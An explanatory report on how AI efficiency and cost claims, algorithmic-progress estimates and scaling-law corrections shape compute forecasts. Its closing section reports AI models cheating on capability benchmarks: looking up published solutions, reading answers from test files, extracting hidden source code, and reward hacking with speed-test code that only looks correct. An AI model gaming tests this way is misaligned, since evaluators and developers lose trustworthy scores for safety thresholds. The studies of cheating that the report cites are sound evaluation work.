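| About $500 million | A year of DeepSeek's operations | Interconnects' rough guess, from chips, electricity and staff |
| About $1.6 billion | Servers | Patel and colleagues' belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs |
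| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues' own analysis |

The last three rows don't estimate the cost of V3. DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two also used them for trading and for answering users' requests. If there were 50,000 GPUs, V3's final run used about 0.6% of their annual capacity. The server estimate is hard to check, and a summary by OODA Loop gives it as $1.3 billion.

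Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure "wrong". It is wrong as the cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek didn't present it that way. DeepSeek listed the exclusions next to the number, and other people left them out. The abstract's phrase "full training" is easy to misread, though the abstract gives only GPU-hours and no dollar amount. The TurboQuant paper was misleading in a way that DeepSeek's report wasn't, because it never disclosed that RaBitQ had run on a single processor core. Interconnects had called it "deceptive" to price a model by its final run alone, but later added a note saying that its criticism was mostly about the public reaction.

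V3's figure can also be compared fairly with figures for other training runs. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on a similar amount of text, took 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3. Both numbers cover only the training run. V3's $5.6 million can't be meaningfully compared with a rival's annual budget, which would also cover experiments and salaries.

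### DeepSeek-R1's $294,000

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025, but didn't publish its cost until that September, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to the updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, an earlier version, 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 to train R1 itself. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, which cost $294,000 at $2 per hour.

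DeepSeek started both R1-Zero and R1 from V3's base model, so the $294,000 it reported for the R1 stage comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The R1 stage accounts for about 5% of the two published costs combined. DeepSeek also tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 GPUs, but its cost table omits this work. A report carried by CTV News described the $294,000 as much lower than the figures for US rivals, but this compares one added stage with the training of whole models.

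The disclosure tested earlier guesses. Epoch AI had put the added cost at about $1 million, 3.4 times the disclosed figure, and had warned that its largest uncertainty was the amount of data in each training step. Patel and colleagues had claimed that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computing because the number would reveal more GPUs than the company's account implied. The published runs used 512 GPUs, a quarter of the number DeepSeek had already disclosed for V3, so the table doesn't support that explanation. It doesn't rule it out either, because it omits failed runs.

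### A reasoning model for under $50

In February 2025, several news outlets reported that researchers had matched OpenAI's reasoning models for less than $50. The model was s1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) trained it in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. Muennighoff told TechCrunch that renting the compute would cost about $20, according to Charles Bailey's post *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘Reasoning’ Model* (2025).

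Those 7 hours covered only the last step of training. Muennighoff and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished model that Alibaba releases for free. It already scored 84.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and s1 scored 93.0%. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 problems, the score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model, which had been trained on trillions of tokens, could already reason and that their training activated this ability.

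By the six-operations rule, pre-training the 32-billion-parameter base model takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens. On H100s running at a quarter of their maximum 16-bit speed, at $2 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly $430,000. Pre-training on several trillion tokens probably cost Alibaba more than a million dollars.

The training examples also came from a much more expensive model. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then had two Qwen models attempt the questions, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the attempts, and filtered the examples down to 1,000. The $20 covers neither this preparation nor the cost of developing Gemini. On AIME, s1 nearly matched Gemini's score of 60.0%.

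The s1 figure also leaves out the experiments that make the work interesting as research. To show that 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough, the team also trained on all 59,000, which took 394 GPU-hours. That run cost about $1,100 at the same price per GPU-hour, 56 times as much as the headline run, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem.

The word "rivaling" in the headlines also needs qualifying. s1 beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, by 56.7% to 44.6% on the AIME math competition, but lost by 59.6% to 73.3% on a test of graduate-level science. The full o1 beat s1 on all three tests in the paper. Part of s1's AIME score came from making it reason for longer, which raises the cost of each use.

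Muennighoff and colleagues were open about this. They name the base model in their abstract, which contains no dollar figure, and they report the 394-hour run. Even Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* warned further down that nobody could train such a model from scratch for that amount. The $20 figure is still useful to someone who wants to repeat the last step with the released data and code.

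### How much goes to experiments

The best evidence on the share of computing that goes to final runs comes from company accounts. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared those bills with their estimates of what the final runs of the companies' released models had cost. For OpenAI, they used Epoch's earlier estimates of both amounts.

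| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For each dollar the companies spent on a final training run, they spent another $3.40 to $9.40 on research computing. That money paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

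The exact percentages are uncertain. Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and how efficiently the chips ran, and their main text and appendix give different efficiency ranges for reinforcement learning. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. Final runs would be the majority of spending at all three companies only if these errors were very large and all in the same direction.

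If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, V3's $5.6 million would mean that its total research computing cost $25 million to $58 million. This is somewhat higher than Interconnects' estimate of $17 million to $28 million, including the final run. Both ranges include experiments that will have helped later models, so neither is strictly the cost of V3. Companies behind the leaders might also need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from three companies.

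Computing is also only part of the budget. In a separate breakdown based on press reports, Epoch AI lists $4.1 billion for training models at Anthropic, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

### An emissions estimate that was 88 times too high

In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that one AI project had emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The project was a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many network designs. Google had used it to design a language model called the Evolved Transformer but hadn't published how much energy the search took. Strubell and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of training steps in the search by the time a full-size model needs per step. They assumed ordinary GPUs and an average US data center.

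Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's true emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate. That estimate overlooked that the search had tested its designs on a much smaller task, which inflated the result by a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of about 4.7 came from Google's more efficient chips and data center. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, and one member had led the original search, so they had an interest in a low number, but they were also the only people with the records.

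News coverage made the error worse by presenting the 284 tons, a bad estimate for the search, as the emissions from training a single model. Strubell and colleagues had listed an ordinary training run of a large Transformer separately, at 192 pounds, less than a tenth of a ton.

### Disclosing the whole project

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, uses a checklist to ask authors how much computing each experiment used and whether the full project needed more than the paper reports, for instance because of failed runs. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) lists about 80 GPU-hours for one set of experiments and at most 768 for another, and reports that the whole project used roughly twice the headline amount, a ratio readers would otherwise have to guess.

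Papers that report dollars still differ in which costs they include. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the cost of searching for good settings and selecting the final model in its own method's total. For some rival methods, it has to infer GPU-hours from published training scripts, which may not reflect earlier tuning. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports 2,020 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each and lists AI model fees separately. It counts only the time the GPUs were in use, excludes an unrecorded warm-up period, and estimates that some missing logs would add about 6%. A reader can recalculate that cost with a different price or with more of the costs included.

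Stock market filings have so far revealed more about large developers' costs than research papers have. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is preparing for a possible listing. If its filing separates research computing from other costs, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's did, outsiders could replace some of the guesses about its total spending with audited figures.

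## Effects on forecasts of computing needs

Forecasters of AI computing estimate how many chips developers will need and how capable a model developers can train with a given number of chips. Both estimates depend on how fast training methods improve, so they could be badly wrong if papers routinely overstate improvements. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress are less vulnerable to this problem than one might expect, because researchers fitted them to the results of finished models rather than adding up the speedups that papers claimed. Those estimates have other weaknesses, some of them more serious.

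### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures the gain by how much more computation the old methods would need to match the new ones. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, using methods three times as efficient as last year's, the model has 3 × 10²⁵ operations of effective compute by last year's standard.

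A simple forecast gives each factor a steady yearly growth rate and multiplies them:

effective compute after *t* years = compute today × (hardware growth × algorithmic growth)ᵗ

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. The table combines that rate with three published estimates of algorithmic progress.

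| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a 1,000-fold increase | Years if physical compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 8.6x | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| 2.83x | 11.6x | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 6x | 24.6x | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The choice of estimate moves the date by only a year while hardware keeps growing, but would move it by more than five years if that growth stopped.

A planner who needs a certain amount of effective compute can divide it by the algorithmic gain to get the physical compute required. An overstated gain leads the planner to order too few chips.

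### Multiplying three claims

Suppose three papers each report a 2x gain, and a forecaster multiplies them to get 8x. If each gain is really 1.2x, the combined gain is about 1.7x, and the forecaster has overestimated it by a factor of 4.6. A developer relying on this forecast for a job that would take 8,000 GPUs with the old methods would order 1,000 but need about 4,600.

Forecasters often convert errors in efficiency claims into months of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, an error of 4.6x equals about ten months of progress (12 × ln 4.6 ÷ ln 6). At 2.83x a year, it equals nearly 18 months. Smaller errors also compound. Controlled re-runs put the gain from the optimizer Muon between 1.1x and 1.4x. If three independent methods each had that range, their combined gain would be uncertain by a factor of about two.

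Multiplying speedups is also correct only if the gains don't overlap. For example, the processors in a training run might spend half the time waiting for data. One method removes the waiting by compressing the data, and another by loading it earlier. Each gives a 2x speedup alone, but the two together still give 2x.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They replaced four of its components with older versions: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. The gains from the modern versions multiply to 3.55x when measured one at a time, but the combined gain was 1.33x. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers displaced, and found a gain of 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplication.

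The two comparisons provide weaker evidence than they appear to. The prediction of 21.7x already includes the 3.55x, and both predictions are too high by about the same factor of 2.7, so the comparisons measure the same shortfall twice. The 1.33x also comes from trend lines fitted across many model sizes, while the individual gains came from single training runs. A footnote gives the combined gain from single runs as 2.7x, which is a fairer comparison with the predicted 3.55x and much closer to it. Multiplying the individual gains therefore overstated the combined gain by perhaps a third, rather than by a factor of 2.7.

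Forecasters also need to know the model size at which a gain was measured. In one large re-run, optimizer gains shrank as models grew, so applying the small-model figure to a large run would overstate the saving. Other innovations become more valuable as models grow.

### Estimates from finished models

Forecasts usually started from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It related each model's loss to its size, training data and date to estimate how much less computation later models needed for the same loss. The estimated gain was 2.83x a year, or 22,000x over the period.

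Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with benchmark scores. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they first had to put different tests on one scale:

1. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two numbers are equal.
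2. They looked at families of models trained with the same recipe in several sizes. Within a family, capability should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and they called the slope *k*.
3. They wrote capability as *k* × log(compute) + *b*, where *b* stands for the quality of the methods, and measured how fast *b* had risen among the leading models.

The yearly gain is e^(rise in *b* ÷ *k*). With a rise of 0.297 and a slope of 0.168, that is about 6x.

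This calculation doesn't use any paper's headline claim. If an optimizer's creators report a 2x gain and the true gain is 1.1x, the capability of models trained with it reflects only the 1.1x, and so does the estimate. The estimate can still be inflated indirectly. Developers may tune models to the benchmarks, which raises measured capability without a matching rise in general ability. The compute figure may also leave out work, such as training a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% doesn't include training the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from the trend.

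The slope is a much bigger weakness. It is based on twelve Meta models, four each from Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 models alone give 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20x, and the authors don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. Their full range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x, and the effect of a few exaggerated papers is very small compared with that range.

The 2024 estimate has its own problem, which one of its creators, Anson Ho, described in Epoch AI's newsletter. The calculation assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most computing power also have the best methods, the calculation can't properly separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill, who raised the point, found that growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated, and Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".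 Published estimates range from 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho guesses about 10x when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, shows how the high figures arise. It considers 13 capability levels and, for those with enough models, estimates how quickly the least compute needed to reach them fell between 2023 and 2025. The yearly rates run from 2x, for a level with only two models, to about 30,000x. A weighted average of their logarithms gives 57x, and the median is 16x. Removing two models lowers the average to 44x. Commenters objected to this sensitivity and pointed out that later models are more likely to have had benchmark-specific tuning. The author called the tuning an important limitation but considered 44x to be in line with the original result. Taking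 other evidence into account, the author expected roughly 20x over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2x and 200x. These rates are also narrower than what most forecasters want to know, because they measure how quickly followers can match an existing model with less compute, and followers can learn from that model's outputs.

### When the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues came at the question from the other end, by testing innovations one at a time and seeing whether they added up to 22,000x. On small models, they didn't come close. The tested changes gave 7.9x in total, and published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised that to about 76x. (This multiplies separate gains, which their own experiment had shown to be too generous, so the shortfall is if anything larger.)

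They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The loss, minus a floor that no model can get below, is proportional to compute^−0.067 for LSTMs and compute^−0.093 for modern Transformers. These exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. At the scale of notable models in 2017, the advantage was roughly 77x.

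Extrapolating to 2023 budgets of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives an efficiency gain of 352x from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7x from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6x from everything else. Together these multiply to 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The 2024 estimate had attributed only about a fifth of the total to the Transformer.

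If this is right, the two growth rates in the forecast are not independent. A forecaster who assumes that chip supply stalls while algorithms keep improving at 2.83x a year would count gains that appear only when compute grows. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by zero when measured against ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2x.

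The result calls for great caution because it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485x to 35,860x, a range that includes the 22,000x the study was meant to explain. The result also depends on how well the LSTM was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate at each size, but they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them, and they accept that a more thorough search might narrow the gap. The largest factor in their account may therefore be overstated, as any speedup over an older method may be if the older method was poorly tuned.

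Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale has little effect on measured efficiency gains if developers compare each model with the previous year's. In an example with made-up numbers, a company trains a 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, a gain of 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. The correction is modest over one year, but comparisons with a ten-year-old design can be wrong by orders of magnitude. The argument depends on Davidson's guess about how companies measure progress, and companies could settle that question by publishing both figures.

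### Anthropic's training compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on how much compute each model used, which outsiders have to guess for most leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that those guesses had typically been too high for Claude models. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute was still perhaps the most important resource.

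The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a more specific statement by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, says the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. A reply in the thread points out that the very largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

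Overestimating the computation a model used makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. If outsiders credit a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and it used 5 × 10²⁵, its methods are four times as efficient as they appear. The yearly rate is wrong only if the size of the error changes over time, because overestimates by the same factor in both years cancel out. McCandlish gave an upper limit rather than a figure for each model, so outsiders can't recalculate the rate yet. Anthropic has a stake in how good its methods look, but it also has the records.

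OpenAI has also released internal data on the pre-training losses of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this. Loss over time doesn't show how much of the change came from more compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so a shift towards code in the training data could explain part of the acceleration.

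### The falling price of a benchmark score

Estimates of the computing needed to run models depend on cost per answer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

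They explain that the price in that example fell much faster than average because the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first. The rate is 75x a year initially and 4.7x two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach that level can charge a premium. A forecaster who applied the early rate to an established service would greatly overestimate the savings. Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips, so 13x does not measure improvements in algorithms alone.

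Benchmark-specific tuning would make the price appear to fall faster than it really did. If a cheap new model reaches 75% partly because its developers trained it on similar questions, it matches the older model's score but not its general ability. The price fell faster on mathematics (16x to 19x a year) than on puzzles based on games (7x to 10x). Tuning could produce that pattern, since developers train heavily on mathematics, but so could real progress in mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding of an even wider gap between two mathematics tests, with the cost of a correct answer falling 24.5x a year on MATH 500 and 3.23x on AIME 2024.

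In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for each model's benchmark results. Zhu then removed benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. This barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the estimated rate at which prices fell by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. Benchmarks that are good enough to rank models can therefore be too unreliable for measuring how fast prices fall.

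Zhu's index fell only about 2.1x a year before that correction, so a factor of 1.6 changes it substantially. A factor of that size would change Roodman and Bye's 13x to about 8x or 21x, depending on its direction, and either would still be a steep fall. Epoch AI's newsletter likewise treats tuning as a reason to be only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent beyond the tests.

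Zhu found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use per task grew faster than the price per token fell. This is a more serious problem for anyone forecasting total computing.

### A scaling law and its corrections

The best-documented case in which a measurement choice affected computing plans concerns how to spend a training budget. A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. A scaling law says how the best model size grows with the budget:

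best size ∝ computeᵃ

In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan, working with OpenAI, published values of the exponent *a* well above one half. The value was 0.88 for a fixed batch size and 0.73 in the version most people quote. At 0.73, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that *a* was about 0.5, which means that the same increase in compute should go to a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on almost five times as much text, using a similar total number of operations.

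In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked out where the difference came from by reproducing the 0.88 result and then correcting one choice at a time. The last column is calculated here from the exponents.

| Setup | Exponent *a* | Growth in best model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | about 0.88 | 58x |
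| Last layer included in the count | 0.699 | 25x |
| Warm-up also corrected | 0.603 | 16x |
| Optimizer also tuned | 0.518 | 11x |

The largest correction was to count the computation in a model's last layer, which the 2020 team had left out. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a choice of token. Its share of the computation is small in a large model but can be more than half in a small one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, internal vectors of 256 numbers and four ordinary layers, the last layer has about 13 million weights and the rest have about 3 million. Leaving it out makes the best small models look smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster than it does.

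The learning rate warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should need only 200 million tokens for its entire training. Small models therefore needed far more text than they should have, which also steepened the curve. The last correction was ordinary tuning. Porian and colleagues made it without learning rate decay, although Hoffmann's team had attributed the 2020 result to the decay schedule.

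Using the exponent of 0.73, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute following the 2020 advice would waste. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, a developer who followed it would need 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed the 2022 advice. Their formula gives about 7 times at 10²³ operations and 18 times at 10²⁴, so the error grew with the size of the run, and the largest runs needed the most planning. They warn that nobody knows which recipe many developers used, so these figures estimate what following the 2020 advice would waste, not what developers actually wasted.

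The 2022 paper also had errors. It estimated the exponent by three methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data for the third method from the published graphs. The original fit was poor because the fitting software had stopped too soon, and rounding in the printed values added further bias. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably made fewer than 500. Once corrected, the third method agreed with the other two.

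*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed this with a more precise reading of the same graphs. It found that the interval is about 0.045 wide, not 0.001 as reported, and that the central value is still 0.50. A planner can tolerate the wider interval because, over a thousandfold increase in compute, an uncertainty of 0.045 changes the recommended model size by a factor of 1.4, while the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 changes it by a factor of 4.9.

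### Two falls in chip shares

Investors also forecast computing needs, and twice they appeared to react to an efficiency claim. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% amid alarm about DeepSeek, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. In March 2026, shares in memory-chip makers fell within days of Google's post about TurboQuant. One simple explanation is that investors believed the claims and expected developers to buy fewer chips.

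The timing doesn't fit that reading well. DeepSeek published its $5.576 million figure in December 2024, a month before share prices fell. In between, it released R1, which approached OpenAI's best reasoning models and was free to download, so investors had good reasons to worry about American companies' profits whatever V3 had cost to train. TurboQuant's results had been public for almost a year when Google's post appeared, so the post brought publicity but very little new evidence. Shares that have risen a long way can also fall sharply on any bad news, so the price falls alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

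Analysts at SemiAnalysis objected in 2025 that DeepSeek's figure left out research, staff and hardware. The 6x saving claimed for TurboQuant applies only to the KV cache. For example, if an 8-billion-parameter model's weights take up 16 gigabytes and the cache for 15 long requests takes up another 8, shrinking the cache sixfold reduces the total from 24 gigabytes to 17.3, a saving of 28%. If the operator already stores the cache in 8-bit numbers, the total falls from 20 gigabytes to 17.3, a saving of 13%. An operator could also use the freed memory to serve more people, and would then buy no less memory than before.

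### Efficiency and total demand

The idea that efficiency can raise consumption goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed it in the use of coal. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies this idea to language models, arguing that people will spend more on AI as each level of ability gets cheaper.

The effect of efficiency gains on total computing depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose methods become *g* times as efficient, the price falls to match, and people run *g*ᵉ times as many tasks, where *e* measures the response to price. Each task takes 1/*g* of the computation, so total computing changes by a factor of *g*ᵉ⁻¹. The table shows this factor for the three papers whose claimed gains multiplied to 8x when the true gain was 1.7x.

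| Response to price, *e* | Forecast of total computing, from the claimed 8x | Outcome, from the true 1.7x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 times today's | 0.76 times |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |

Inflated claims lead buyers to order too few chips when the elasticity of demand, *e*, is below 1, and too many when it is above 1. They make no difference when *e* is exactly 1. A forecaster who accepts the Jevons argument, which implies that *e* is above 1, should therefore worry that exaggerated papers will cause overbuilding.

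Spending has risen while prices fell. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the cost of a fixed task fell 13x a year over the same period, a fourfold rise in spending would pay for 52 times as many tasks, which corresponds to an *e* of about 1.5.

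That figure probably overstates how much people respond to price. Much of the spending goes on training, and customers would have bought more even at the same prices because Anthropic's models became able to do work that no model could do before at any price. Zhu's finding that completed tasks stopped getting cheaper also suggests the figure is too high, because a price that didn't fall can't have caused the extra use.

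## Effects on measured trends in AI capability

AI models have become far more capable in the past two years. The corrections below don't reverse that trend, but they cast doubt on how well particular scores measure it. Evaluators often test whether AI can do AI research by asking it to make a program faster, so the faults that inflate a paper's speedup can also inflate a model's score. Some scores on coding and security benchmarks fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when researchers looked for cheating. If newer models cheat more than older ones, the scores also overstate the rate of progress, but the evidence on this is mixed.

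### Why evaluators use speedup tasks

A timer can measure a program's speed in seconds, whereas most research is hard to grade automatically and an idea may take months to prove useful. Writing faster code also matters in itself because it lets a developer run more experiments or train a larger model on the same chips, so an AI that can do it could speed up the development of its successors. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) gives this as a reason for studying kernels, and roughly estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

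METR's study used KernelBench, where a model has to beat a plain PyTorch program. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder standard by comparing each model's changes with a human expert's on 102 tasks from ten existing codebases. According to GSO's leaderboard, a model succeeds if its code passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. If the expert made an operation 10 times as fast, the model has to make it at least 9.5 times as fast.

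Other tests cover more of a researcher's job. For RE-Bench, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR built seven open-ended research engineering problems. To compare AI agents with people, they had 61 human experts make a total of 71 eight-hour attempts. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have included tasks such as speeding up a kernel or a small model's training program.

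The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware. The optimizer Muon first became known there. The fixed loss means that entries are compared at the same model quality, but optimizer gains may shrink as models grow, so falling record times may be a poor guide to speedups in large training runs.

A developer might use scores like these in a safety decision by setting a threshold in advance, such as the speedup an expert would reach in a day, and treating any model below it as unable to automate that work. Forecasters care more about the rate of improvement, which they extrapolate. For example, in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and concludes that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

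### A level that is too high and a trend that is too steep

Cheating can distort these two uses differently. In this invented example, three models are released one after another, with true average speedups of 2x, 3x and 4.5x. The last column shows how many more releases a forecaster would expect before a model reaches 20x.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Growth per release | Releases until 20x |
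|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speedups | 2x | 3x | 4.5x | 1.5x | 3.7 |
| Level error | 3x | 4.5x | 6.8x | 1.5x | 2.7 |
| Trend error | 2x | 4.5x | 10.1x | 2.25x | 0.8 |

In the second row, cheating makes every score 1.5 times too high. The growth rate is still correct, and the forecast is one release too early no matter how distant the target is. But if a developer has set a safety threshold at 4x, the second model appears to cross it, although the third is the first to actually do so.

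In the third row, cheating doesn't affect the first model's score, but it inflates the second's by a factor of 1.5 and the third's by 2.25. The forecaster also gets the growth rate wrong, and the error in the forecast date grows the further ahead the target is.

### Scores before and after correction

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 AI models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's own files. Telling them not to cheat and threatening automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

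The corrected figure may not match the models' true ability, because a model that looked up an answer might have found it without cheating, and the audit can't show whether it would have. The true figure is 26.1% if the models would have failed every task on which they cheated, and 41.5% if they would have solved all of them honestly. METR (2026) reports a similar problem in measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

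Cheating on the longest tasks is especially damaging because those tasks determine the strongest models' time horizons. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

GSO's speed tests have a similar problem. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes a detector that asks GPT-5 several times whether a model's code is a real improvement and takes the majority verdict. It classified 30% of attempts as reward hacking, and 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, because consecutive rows can be read much faster. Its code checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so it would treat the list 0, 1, 2, 7,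 4 as consecutive and return the wrong rows.

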